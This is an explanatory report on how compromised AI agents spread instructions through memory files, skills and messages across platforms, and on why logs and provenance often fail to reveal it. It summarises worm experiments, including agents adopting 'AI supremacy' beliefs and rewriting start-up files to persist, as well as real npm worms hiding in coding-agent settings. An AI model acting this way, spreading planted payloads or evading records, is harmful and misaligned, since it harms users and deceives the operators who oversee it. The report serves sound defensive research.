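# Detecting and containing a compromised AI agent that moves between platforms, with and without a verifiable history

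## What a compromised agent, a move between platforms and a verifiable history are

An AI agent is a language model and the software that runs it, along with its stored state, tools and credentials. Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop in which the software has the model plan a step, carries out that step through a tool, feeds the result back to the model and starts again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes organisations that already use such agents for documents, customer queries and program code, and whose agents are starting to deal with those of other organisations. A platform is a system under one operator that agents run on or whose services they use.

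An AI agent is compromised when an attacker changes how it behaves. The attacker rarely needs to alter the model, because a few lines in a file the agent reads may be enough. Agents hand work to one another and can run in more than one place, so the change may turn up far from where it began. Responders then have to notice the altered agent, trace where the change came from and where it went, stop it, and clean up. How well they can do this depends partly on what records exist and whether they can trust records that others kept.

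### What an attacker can alter

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed during training. It keeps nothing from one session to the next. An agent appears to remember things because the surrounding software (the harness) writes them to a file or database and later reads them back into the model's input. This stored material is the agent's persistent state. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) counts a resource as persistent state, whatever its file name, if changing it can influence the agent's future decisions, its use of tools or what it knows.

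OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is a convenient example because *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines an installation of it by comparing disk images taken before and after each action.

| Part of the agent | What it does | Where OpenClaw keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text and chooses the next step | Often with an outside provider; the configuration holds only its name and settings |
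| Instructions | Set the persona, the rules and the notes on the local environment | Text files such as SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md and TOOLS.md |
| Skills | Guide the model through particular tasks | SKILL.md files |
| Memory | Holds facts and notes from earlier sessions | MEMORY.md and one file per day |
| Configuration and schedule | Choose the model, channels and permissions; start recurring tasks | openclaw.json, a file of scheduled jobs, HEARTBEAT.md |
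| Credentials | Open the model provider's service and the messaging accounts | Mostly separate credential files; the Telegram token sits in openclaw.json |
| Tools | Carry out actions such as running a command | OpenClaw's own program code |

Much of this is plain text, and the agent has permission to write to some of it so that it can keep notes. An attacker can therefore alter those parts without access to the machine. In the threat model of Chen and colleagues, the attacker can only place content where the agent will read it, in a web page, a message or the output of a tool. The misled agent then makes the changes itself, using its own account and permissions.

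Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, puts the matter in one expression. The probability that a deployed agent takes an action *a* is

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h)

where θ stands for the weights, x for the current input, e for the environment (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), m for memory and configuration, and h for the state and policy of the harness. Someone who changes m or h changes the probabilities while θ stays exactly as it was. The new behaviour may also lie dormant until some condition holds, say the mention of a certain topic, and the agent works normally in between. A test of the bare model in a chat window therefore cannot certify the same model inside a particular harness. Attackers can alter weights too, for instance by circulating a doctored copy of an open model, but that is a different attack and investigators need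 different evidence to find it.

The cases that matter here differ from ordinary prompt injection because they persist. In ordinary prompt injection, an agent mistakes outside text for an instruction, and the effect usually ends with the session. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* explains that in memory poisoning, the agent stores the planted fact or instruction and may act on it weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. It is uncertain how often this happens outside laboratories. IT Pro's sources say that memory poisoning has mostly been demonstrated by researchers and that attackers do not yet use it widely. A related method has reached at least one real machine. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security firm Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's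 Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes and contained instructions for any agent that read it to install malware and send out session tokens. The firm reproduced the attack on two widely used coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, but could not determine how the file had arrived. This is one vendor's account of one machine, so it shows that someone has tried the method but gives little evidence of how common it is.

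In any kind of record, a malicious update to an agent's memory can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate one. Chen and colleagues point out that both can come from the same account, touch the same file and use the same operation. An observer who has only those three facts can't tell them apart. An entry showing only that an agent added a line to its memory is therefore not a sign of compromise. The observer also needs to know what the line contained and where it came from.

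### Three things that "moving" can mean

An agent's state can leave one host and resume on another. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, separate a persistent part (identity, memory and the versioned body of code, prompts and tools) from parts that an operator can replace: the model, the harness, the host and the chat accounts. An instruction planted in memory belongs to the persistent part, so it survives a change of model or server, which is meant to preserve memory. Zhao and Zhao also distinguish migration, after which only the new execution has authority to continue, from replication, in which two executions start from the same saved state. If someone copies the agent's directory to a second server, both copies carry the same identifier, which then no longer identifies a single running agent. Their protocol for agents built to change hosts makes cooperating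 copies yield to one another, but it cannot stop a detached copy whose credentials still work.

An agent can also act on other platforms through its accounts without moving. OpenClaw's central process connects one agent to Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack and other services at the same time. Each service's operator can see the agent's account there, but not the memory or instructions behind it. The operator can suspend that account, but this doesn't change the agent or stop it from acting through its other accounts.

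In the remaining case, the attacker's instruction passes from one agent to others through a message, a shared file or a delegated task, while the agents themselves stay where they are. A handoff is any transfer of a task, message, file or whole agent from one agent or platform to another. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report text that agents wrote to persistent files, later read again and passed on over three hops between different agent frameworks. The receiving agent has its own name, owner and credentials, so shutting down the first agent does not stop it. The receiving agent also cannot tell from the handoff that anything is wrong. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions as they run, notes that the instructions may look legitimate in the receiver's own context.

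These cases call for different responses, and one incident can contain more than one of them.

### An invented example

The following incident is invented. Sixty agents run on three platforms with separate operators: 20 on platform A, 25 on B and 15 on C. Agent P runs on A and handles purchasing.

| Day | What happens | Platforms that could hold a log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P reads a poisoned document on A and stores an instruction from it in its memory | A |
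| 2 | P hands a task to agent Q on B, and the instruction goes with it | A and B |
| 4 | An operator copies P's state to C, where a second P starts; the first keeps running on A | A and C |
| 6 | Q writes the instruction to a folder open to 12 other agents on B, and 3 of them read it | B |
| 9 | C raises an alarm about its P | C |

The second P is one of C's fifteen agents. By day 9 the instruction has reached six of the sixty agents: P on A, P on C, Q, and the three on B that read the folder. Those three may or may not follow the instruction. The scope of a compromise is the set of agents, state, credentials and actions it has reached, so a full account would also include the memory entry, the file in the folder, and whatever the six agents have done since the instruction reached them.

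C knows about one agent. No platform's own log covers the whole route, and C has no right to inspect the other platforms' logs. Reid and colleagues call this the loss of unilateral reach. An organisation can examine and stop any agent in a system where it governs them all, but in an environment it shares with other organisations, it depends on what they have agreed to do.

### Logs, histories and what makes a history verifiable

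A log is the raw record that one platform keeps of events on it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists what an agent's log should contain, including messages in and out, prompt construction, tool calls, permission checks, skill installations, credential use and memory updates. According to the paper, most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. OpenClaw keeps detailed session transcripts, but it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old the next time its logger starts. Gruber and Hilgert also found that it does not store the full context the model had when it chose an action. If P had run on OpenClaw, the runtime log of day 0 could easily be gone by day 9. The transcript would probably survive, but it would not be enough to establish everything that P's model had read.

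A history is the joined record of what an agent read, wrote, did and handed over, in order, across platforms. It is weakest where the separate records are joined. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not who started the task. B could be in this position with Q. It is also unclear who should join the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, but three separate operators may well not share one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that logs supporting reconstruction across organisations still need to be specified.

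Two related terms describe content rather than events. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content or state came from and what it derives from. A taint label marks content that came from an untrusted source or derives from such content. If the line in P's memory had provenance, it would be possible to trace it to the document of day 0. A taint label would at least have marked the line as untrusted when P passed it to Q.

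A history is verifiable when someone other than its keeper can check its origin, order and integrity, and can notice gaps. Origin means that each entry has an identifiable writer, so C can distinguish a record from A's server from one that P wrote about itself. Integrity means that later changes can be detected. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a definition of tamper-evident records that requires modifications, deletions and gaps to be detectable afterwards. Hash chains and signatures are the usual means of detecting them. Order shows whether P's state was copied to C before or after P read the document. If it had been copied before, the copy would have been clean, and the alarm on C would need another explanation.

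Completeness is harder, and designers do not always attempt it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system for tamper-evident agent records that is designed to provide integrity, order and checking by third parties. It explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because it protects only the events that reach the recorder and does not guarantee that all of them will. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows why signing cannot fix this. If the agent's software leaves an action out of its log, the log and its signatures are the same as if the action had never happened, so someone who reads only the log cannot tell whether it did. In Zhao's example, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's correctly signed log shows three.

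One authentic entry is enough to establish that an agent on B read the folder, but to establish that the other nine did not, B needs a record that would have captured every read. Clearing agents therefore requires a much more complete history than finding the ones that were reached.

That leaves independence from the agent. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness writes the record in each one. They then gave one harness a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records in 28 runs, omitting a model reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because such a chain can only protect entries from alteration after they are written, whether or not they are true.

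This result has limited bearing here, because an attacker who plants a line in P's memory has not rewritten P's harness, which may keep recording accurately while the agent misbehaves. The more relevant dangers are that the agent can write to the log file, or that the harness omits things even without an attack. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a coding harness, as released and with no attacker. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, it left replies it had rejected out of its record. They noticed only because their test environment kept a second record of the traffic between harness and model. When they compared the two on altered records from runs with that vendor's model, they caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. A second recorder therefore helps a great deal if the actions in question pass through it, but comparing records can't reveal an action that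 bypassed every recorder.

### What is at stake on day 9

Responders can do some of their work without a verifiable history. C can cut off its own P at once. The three operators could also halt all sixty agents, which would stop the six that the instruction reached along with the fifty-four it didn't. Matsuoka argues from analysis, not experiment, that four controls are the most reliable against compromises of this kind: outside checks on what an agent may do, protected means of recovery, isolation against spread, and provenance for stored state, which is the only one of the four that is itself a sort of history.

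Other steps seem to depend more on the history. C's log cannot contain the events of day 0 or day 2. The copied memory of P may hold some trace of them, but C would have to trust the same state it suspects. Whoever restores P from a snapshot, a saved copy of its persistent state at a known time, has to know that the snapshot must be older than day 0. The question for each step, from noticing the agent to letting it run again, is whether it fails without the history or only becomes harder.

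## How altered behaviour passes from one platform to another

In the invented incident, the attacker acted only once, by leaving a poisoned document where agent P would read it. The agents then passed the instruction on during ordinary work. Since 2024, several research groups have built attacks that spread this way. Their results range from chains that hardly ever break to ideas that mostly stop at the second agent. Real outbreaks in May and June 2026 also used coding agents' configuration files, but ordinary malicious code spread them.

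### What the attacker can do

Researchers usually assume the attacker is an outsider with no special access. In Zha and Wang's threat model, the attacker can post messages in channels where agents are present and put text into documents or web pages that agents may process. The attacker also knows roughly how agent frameworks, the software packages people use to build agents, work. The attacker can't open an agent's files, change its code, exploit a conventional software flaw or access the model's weights. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can also control what certain web addresses return and publish skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw. ClawHub scans uploads for malware but does not require anyone to review them.

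Any member of a group chat has the most important of these powers, and they are enough because people often use agents in settings their designers didn't plan for. A personal assistant such as OpenClaw treats incoming messages as coming from a trusted owner, which is reasonable while it has one owner. Zha and Wang point out that people also place such assistants in shared channels, where the agents process text from anyone present. The model receives its standing instructions, its owner's requests and a stranger's message as one stream of text, and any part of that stream can affect what it does next.

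### The cycle of spread

Zha and Wang describe five steps. An agent reads the attacker's text (exposure) and saves it, or its own version of it, in persistent state (writing). Later the software loads that state back into the model's input (re-reading). The model, influenced by the text, includes it in a message or a shared file (transmission), and another agent reads it and goes through the same steps (repetition). In the invented incident, exposure and writing both happen on day 0. By day 2, the software has loaded P's memory back into the model's input. P passes the instruction to Q that day, and the cycle starts again on platform B.

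In simplified form, Zha and Wang write the dangerous part of this cycle as

W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃)

where W is a write of untrusted content to a file f, R is a later read that exposes the model to that content, A is a high-risk action, and ≺ means "comes before". A read counts only if the content reaches the model or something else that decides what the agent does. A program that checks the file's format and returns an error code is harmless in this respect. High-risk actions are those that can store, carry out or pass on the attacker's influence, such as running a command or messaging another agent.

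The agent usually has permission for all three operations, so none of them looks wrong on its own. They may also happen far apart, in different sessions or on either side of a restart. A filter that examines one exchange at a time can therefore let all three through. To recognise the sequence, an observer needs a record that connects the later read with the earlier write to the same file.

The cycle can continue without anyone prompting the agent. Many frameworks run an agent at fixed intervals to check a file of pending tasks, such as OpenClaw's HEARTBEAT.md. If the attacker's text is in that file, the agent loads it on its next scheduled turn. If the agent then posts its results in a shared channel, other agents may pick up the text there. Zha and Wang reason that the interval between scheduled turns determines how fast the text spreads, and that with short intervals it could affect every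 reachable agent within minutes, but they publish no measured times.

### From email assistants to different frameworks

This kind of spread was first tested on email. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's Morris II (2024) used assistants that stored incoming mail and retrieved it when they drafted new messages. Matsuoka recounts that a poisoned message could re-enter the model's input this way, copy itself into an outgoing email and take some of the victim's data with it. The tests used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. Over a chain of 20 hops, the attack still worked nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some workflows needed a person to send the draft. Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection, also from 2024, passed malicious instructions directly from one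 model to another within a multi-agent system, but according to Zha and Wang the instructions did not outlast the session.

Zha and Wang's own experiments, published in May 2026, applied the attack to the files of general-purpose agents. Their program searches a framework's source code for files or similar stores that the agent can write to and whose contents later enter the model's input. It found 31 in three open-source frameworks (11, 12 and 8). Twenty-six of these go into the user prompt, which normally holds the current request, and five into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions. Agents followed planted text more often when it arrived in the user prompt, though the paper describes the two rates only as "high" and "lower".

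The team then sent a single message from an unprivileged test account. In each framework, the attack completed its whole cycle and spread through a chain of three agents without further human action. It also spread over three hops between different frameworks that shared a messaging channel, without modification. In a further test, an agent that could only handle files and messages passed the text to one that could run shell commands, which then carried out the attacker's actions with its own greater permissions. The worst effects of a compromise may therefore appear at an agent that the attacker never contacted.

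These results show that such spread is possible but give little idea of how likely it is. Zha and Wang tested two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small and now old. They report 100% compliance for each but don't give the number of attempts. They are also withholding the frameworks' names, the versions, the texts and the results for individual files until the makers have dealt with the problem, so outsiders can't yet repeat the work. They describe the spread as cross-platform propagation, but they operated all the agents themselves. The text moved from one piece of software to another without having to get past a second operator's filters and rules.

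### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues' attack, which first appeared in March 2026, targeted an unmodified release of OpenClaw on an isolated network. They ran 2,250 trials, combining three entry routes, three harmful payloads and five models. The attack reached the agent through a web page it fetched, a malicious skill it installed, or a message posted directly in a chat. The payloads collected information about the host, used up its computing resources, or fetched further instructions from an address under the attacker's control. They counted an agent as infected if the attacker's text was in its core configuration, took effect at the start of a session and spread to new agents.

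The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall and in 82% of those that used a skill. Skills got past the safety behaviour of all five models, while results for the other routes varied widely between models. An infected agent could retry with follow-up messages if its target didn't comply, and Matsuoka notes that retries raised success considerably for several models. The 63% may therefore overstate the chance that a single message succeeds.

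According to Matsuoka's account of the results, once the text was in the configuration, it survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Some models refused to run the harmful command but still stored the text and passed it on. Zhang and colleagues describe these agents as carriers without symptoms. Such an agent may cause trouble on another platform without giving its own operator any reason for alarm. This could be happening in the invented incident, where the alarm comes from C, while P on A may have done nothing that A would notice.

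Zhang and colleagues obtained similar rates with an adapted version of the attack on Hermes Agent, a framework with separate code and additional security mechanisms. This supports their claim that the weakness lies in a common design, in which software trusts instructions it loads from files that the agent can edit. The design doesn't necessarily expose every installation, because the full chain never completed when the agents ran in a sandbox that prevented lasting changes to the host's configuration. But none of the 82 public configurations that the team could analyse had the sandbox switched on.

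### Mind Viruses

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) examines whether agents would adopt an idea from one another in conversation and pass it on. The researchers belong to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or to its fellowship programme, and some of the models they tested are Anthropic's own. In one experiment, six coding agents shared a workspace and a queue of programming tasks, and each ran for 30 turns. One agent had a system prompt that gave it a belief and told it to spread that belief, and its only tool was direct messaging. The beliefs tested were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. Another model had rewritten the system prompts over several rounds, based on how well each version spread.

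At the end, each agent had one more turn to write in its memory file, and a language model scored the file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant it clearly advocated the belief. This is a strict test of adoption, but it would miss an agent that repeated the belief to others without writing it down.

Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune to it, but not to harmless beliefs. In one run, a group of Haiku agents took up the cause of whales and wrote code to interpret their calls. Adoption was low when the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which could talk to the remaining four, because the belief seldom got past the agent in the middle. Even the Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy rarely took truly harmful actions.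 They sent a command to the cloud provider's internal service in one of 20 trials, but more often altered start-up files so that the message would reappear.

A separate test more closely resembles agents on separate platforms. Two agents, each on its own isolated machine, exchange messages, then lose the conversation and keep only their files. The harness imitates OpenClaw and loads a file named SOUL.md into the system prompt. The researchers wrote the payload into the first agent's SOUL.md, let that agent meet new ones, and used the newly infected agents for the next hop. Beliefs from the six-agent experiment spread unreliably here, so the researchers evolved new versions for the chain. Some of these kept their reach and most of their content over many hops.

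Other payloads called for an action, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. For each of the four actions, some versions spread through Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash at rates that stayed fairly constant from hop to hop. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to the AI supremacy payload, was about as susceptible to these as Haiku. Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the payload was already in its own SOUL.md; it removed the payload and warned the other agent. An operator therefore can't infer from one test that a model is safe against a different payload or in a different setting.

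When the researchers added a paragraph to SOUL.md warning about self-spreading patterns of thought, infection fell to almost nothing, and it stayed there when they evolved payloads against the warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected agent to clean its own file.

### Why the results differ

The experiments begin at different points in the cycle. Zha and Wang started from a message or other content that an outsider could supply, as did Zhang and colleagues. Papadopoulos and colleagues planted the first infection themselves, in a place that the assumed outsider can't reach, so they tested only whether an infected agent would infect others. Even with that advantage, the idea spread only weakly over two hops in the coding team, which makes the result more telling.

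Where the payload is stored also affects how often it spreads. In the chain test, 88% of infected agents had stored it in SOUL.md, and these infected the next agent in 55% of encounters. Agents that had stored it in another file did so in 17%, mostly because they never passed it on. This is compatible with Zha and Wang's finding that text in the system prompt is less effective than text in the user prompt, because Papadopoulos and colleagues compared a file that the software always loads with files that the agent has to decide to open. The scheduled task file, which worked best for Zha and Wang, is also loaded automatically. The successful cases therefore seem to share automatic re-reading. Position within the input may have a further effect, but nobody has published its size.

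How far an attack spreads can also depend on how exactly its text is copied. In the AgentWorm tests, which stopped at five hops, attacks through a web address or a skill averaged more than four hops because each new victim received the same original. The average was three when agents had to reproduce the text in their own messages. In the chain test, beliefs often changed as agents retold them, but the infection rate did not fall. After some hops, one payload about agents' dependence on American technology had become a note about dependence on a type of processor and operating system. A responder who searched other agents' memories for the original wording would miss such later versions, but could still use provenance to connect them to the original.

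Warnings worked much better in one test than in another. Papadopoulos and colleagues almost eliminated infection with a one-paragraph warning, but Matsuoka reports that in the AgentWorm tests the most specific written warning only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. The difference may be due to how the payloads were worded. Zhang and colleagues phrased theirs as routine operating steps, while those in the chain test openly asked agents to pass something on, which is what the warning described. Neither team tried its warning against the other's attack, so this remains a guess. An operator would be unwise to assume that a warning will almost eliminate infection.

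The agents in the chain test often had nothing else to do. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with coding tasks frequently focused on those tasks and failed to pass the payload on, and that agents who believed they were on a social network trusted messages less. The team also built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The same methods produced no successful payload there, partly because unrelated posts diluted the message. The team achieved moderate spread only with Gemini 3 Flash, and only after adding conventional malware that overwrote SOUL.md directly.

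### When spread sustains itself

An outbreak grows if each infected agent infects, on average, more than one other before someone stops it. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, if each encounter leads to infection with probability p, the outbreak grows once carriers meet more than about 1/p agents each. At the 55% measured for payloads in SOUL.md, two encounters per carrier would be enough. That figure comes from agents that were deliberately paired, and p was far lower for agents that had been warned.

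The calculation changes when agents differ in how connected they are. Matsuoka works through an example with invented numbers, in which N stands for well-connected agents and S for more isolated ones:

| Each infected agent of type | New infections among N | New infections among S |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| S | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within either group alone, the infection would die out, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below one. Together the groups sustain it, because N agents infect S agents, which then infect N agents again. The largest eigenvalue of this table, which gives the long-run growth per generation, is 1.092. In general, if a and d are the rates within the groups, both below one, and b and c are the rates between them, the exchange is enough to make the infection grow when

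bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here 0.22 exceeds 0.1375. The same arithmetic applies if N and S are two platforms with separate operators. Each operator could find that its own agents infect fewer than one neighbour each and conclude that the outbreak is ending, even though it is growing overall. They would discover the mistake only by combining their records.

### What has happened outside laboratories

There is not yet evidence that text alone spreads widely among agents in the real world. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched activity on Moltbook and found several attempts at this, but no sign that any had been very successful.

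The outbreaks of May and June 2026 instead spread through npm, the public registry from which developers download packages of ready-made JavaScript code. According to the security company Aikido, the Mini Shai-Hulud malware steals a developer's credentials and uses them to publish altered versions of that developer's packages, which then infect whoever installs them. SC Media, summarising a roundup by the software-security organisation OWASP, reports more than 170 affected packages with over 518 million downloads, while Matsuoka reports about 323 packages. The two counts probably belong to different waves, because Hive Security dates the 323 packages to 19 May, while OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) already described the attack on 13 May. SC Media reports that the malware reached two OpenAI employee devices. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed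 user data or altered its software.

These worms are relevant to compromised agents because of where they hid. VentureBeat reports that the malware wrote itself into the settings of the coding agent Claude Code, so that it ran at the start of each session, and into those of the code editor VS Code, so that it ran when a developer opened a folder. It also collected configuration files in which agents keep keys for outside services. Hive Security points out that deleting the infected package doesn't remove these hooks, because they sit in the project's own configuration. If someone copied the project to another machine with that configuration, the hooks would be copied too.

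On 1 June a variant named Miasma appeared in packages published by the software company Red Hat. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account that attackers had taken over through a malicious editor extension. On 29 May they used the account to insert code into packages and to alter configuration files so that other developers who opened the directories containing them would also be infected. The SANS Internet Storm Center counts at least 32 affected packages, with about 80,000 downloads a week. Miasma then spread to Microsoft's code repositories, where, according to Information Security Buzz, it ran when a developer opened a repository in a trusted coding tool. SC Media reports that GitHub disabled 73 of these repositories. Another wave followed on 24 June, when attackers used one maintainer's account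 to update more than 20 package versions in under three seconds, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code*.

The malicious Red Hat packages carried valid provenance attestations, signed statements of where and how a package was built. The SANS Internet Storm Center explains that these statements were correct, because Red Hat's own build system had made the packages using steps the attacker had inserted. Checking an attestation could therefore confirm which system had built a package, but not whether the owner still controlled that system. The same limit would apply to a signed record from platform A showing that P had sent a task to Q.

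These outbreaks confirm that attackers already use agents' configuration to persist, and that one infected project can carry the change to other people's machines. They are not a real-world version of AgentWorm, however. Ordinary program code did the copying, so the attackers did not have to manipulate a model. They also held stolen accounts, which the outsider in the laboratory studies does not have.

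### What is shown, observed and only supposed

Matsuoka sorts evidence of this kind into four levels. Level A covers attacks that researchers carried out under controlled conditions, and Level B covers security problems observed in real systems or released products without proof of malicious intent. Level C covers confirmed incidents or malicious products outside the laboratory, and Level D covers claims without a reproducible observation. He applies the scale to a worst case named after Order 66, the command in *Star Wars* that turns soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders. In the AI version, many agents hold a dormant instruction and have the authority to destroy data, a trigger activates the instruction, and recovery fails.

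| What the evidence concerns | Example | Matsuoka's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Text that persists and spreads between agents | Morris II, AgentWorm | A |
| Planted text that makes a commercial service leak data | EchoLeak, a flaw since patched, with no known victims | B |
| Malicious skills in public registries | 157 confirmed among 98,380 examined | C |
| Malware that persists in coding-agent configuration | Mini Shai-Hulud | C |
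| The complete Order 66 sequence | None found up to 5 August 2026 | Plausible from its parts, but not observed |

Skills were the route that worked best in the AgentWorm trials, and real attackers already use them, though none of the 157 malicious skills is known to have spread by itself. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face also counts as Level C, although no planted instruction passed from agent to agent in it.

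Matsuoka's main rule is that grades for individual steps do not add up to a grade for the whole sequence. Evidence for every step shows that the steps are possible, but not that anyone has carried out the whole sequence or that each step would succeed as often when it depends on the one before. The classification comes from one researcher's preprint, and the Order 66 sequence is far more demanding than the spread of an instruction between a few agents, so its absence is weak evidence about smaller incidents. The rule applies equally to those incidents. Researchers have demonstrated every step of the route from P to Q in a laboratory, but these sources document no real case of an instruction passing through text alone from one operator's agent into the persistent state of another's.

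## Detecting the altered agent

In the invented incident, C raised its alarm on day 9, five days after its copy of P started. C's operator could watch what P did on C during those days but had no record of what had happened to P on A. How early C could have detected the alteration depends on whether P's conduct showed signs of it and on what else C could check.

### Why normal conduct proves little

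An altered agent logs in with the same credentials as before and uses tools it has permission to use. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, points out that current methods authenticate the container and not the content. A valid certificate shows which process is connecting, but not what instructions it has loaded. Limits on which operations an agent may perform can also miss an altered agent, since every step of Zha and Wang's attack was permitted.

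How long a planted instruction stays dormant depends partly on the tasks the agent is given. In tests where the attacker sought a harmful action, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that agents retrieved the poisoned memory in 94–98% of cases when the user's request was close to the attacker's goal, but in only 13–18% when it was not. An operator who gave the agent unrelated tasks would see few signs of tampering. Even an agent that used the poisoned memory could appear to do what the user had asked.

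An agent can retrieve planted text without obeying it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, tested the same planted texts with different models. With the memory system Letta and the model GLM-5.3-Flash, agents retrieved the planted text every time, but their behaviour served the attacker's goal in only 15% of cases. With GPT-5.6-Luna, they retrieved it in 72% of cases but served the attacker's goal in 46%. If C runs its copy of P on a different model from A's, the same memory could do much more harm on C than it did on A. C could then learn little from A's honest report that P had behaved well.

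C could test P before giving it real work. But Otsuka and colleagues note that a model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so one unexpected answer is not a sign of tampering. A clean result is also weak evidence, because the test may not touch the topic that triggers the instruction. If one task in a hundred touches that topic, C would need about 300 random tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99ⁿ first exceeds 0.95 at n = 299). If P obeyed the instruction only half the time, C would need about 600 tasks for the same chance of seeing P obey it.

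C also can't rely on P to report the problem. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested whether agents recognise and resist risks planted in their memory. Most models did badly, and many agents appeared to trust whatever they retrieved. All twelve models also became much less safe with poisoned skills when the malicious part was in a script instead of the skill's description. Some agents do better, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the *Mind Viruses* tests, but C can't assume that an arriving agent will.

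Searching P's files for the attacker's wording can miss the attack, because agents often store a summary of what they read. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells the agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. The agent's summary records this as the user's own workflow, so the outsider's instruction no longer looks like an attack and appears to have the user's authority.

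In tests with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, 93% of attacks on synthetic cases succeeded, both without a defence and with a filter for malicious prompts. A content filter reduced the success rate to 20% but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. It made no difference on cases designed to evade detection. Small open models wrote the memories, so the exact rates may not apply to current commercial agents.

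Even a good summary can lose the origin of a statement. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examined coding agents that condense long conversations to save space, and found that the summary format has no field for where a statement came from. A note from a project's README file therefore reads exactly like a note from the user. An attacker can also forge the label that marks a line as the user's, and the software may later put that line back into the conversation as a genuine user message.

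### What C can know about P on arrival

A platform can often notice a change by comparing an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations measure whether an agent's behaviour drifts from an internal baseline. A could do this because it has seen P handle purchasing since before day 0. C first sees P on day 4, when the instruction is already in P's memory. If C uses the first few days as its baseline, it will count the altered behaviour as normal.

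Without a baseline, C needs some other reason to trust P. Reid and colleagues distinguish three grounds for trust: direct knowledge of an agent's origin, mediation by a third party or shared framework, and inference from behaviour.

C has no direct knowledge of P's origin, because A's operator set P up. Even A knows only the agent as deployed, and the poisoned document altered P's memory afterwards. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a hash of the model's parameters and the software version in an agent's identity document, so that modifying the model would invalidate the identity. P would pass this check, because neither its model nor its software has changed. Knowledge of P's origin would be useful to C only if it included what has happened to P's persistent state since deployment.

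A could vouch for P in good faith and still be wrong. Agents can already present an Agent Card, a document that lists their skills and how to connect to them. A signature on the card identifies its publisher, but no one else has to confirm what the publisher wrote. Otsuka and colleagues add that a receiving service typically has no prior reason to trust the sender's identity provider and no way to check whether the sender delegated its authority properly.

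Reputation scores would not help much either, because P's good record from before day 0 is genuine and would count in its favour. Attackers can also manufacture a reputation by registering many identities that vouch for one another. Reid and colleagues report that investigators traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 human owners. An agreement between A and C would be more useful if it required A to hand over P's history as well as its own assurance.

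The remaining evidence is P's behaviour. According to Reid and colleagues, such evidence builds up only over repeated interactions, and an adversary can easily manipulate it. They advise organisations in open environments to assume that any agent they meet may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. They observe that when malicious instructions cross several organisations, each organisation sees only a small local anomaly, such as an unexpected call to a service or an oddly worded message. C has only five days of one agent's conduct to examine, so it may not find even a small anomaly.

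### When overall accuracy hides the harm

An operator that measures results can still miss a narrow change. In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) simulated a government agent that approves or denies welfare claims. They first instructed it to approve a claim if income was below $40,000 and the household had more than two people. At claim 11 of 40, they wrote a false policy note into its memory, with an instruction to deny applicants from Region B with incomes below $30,000.

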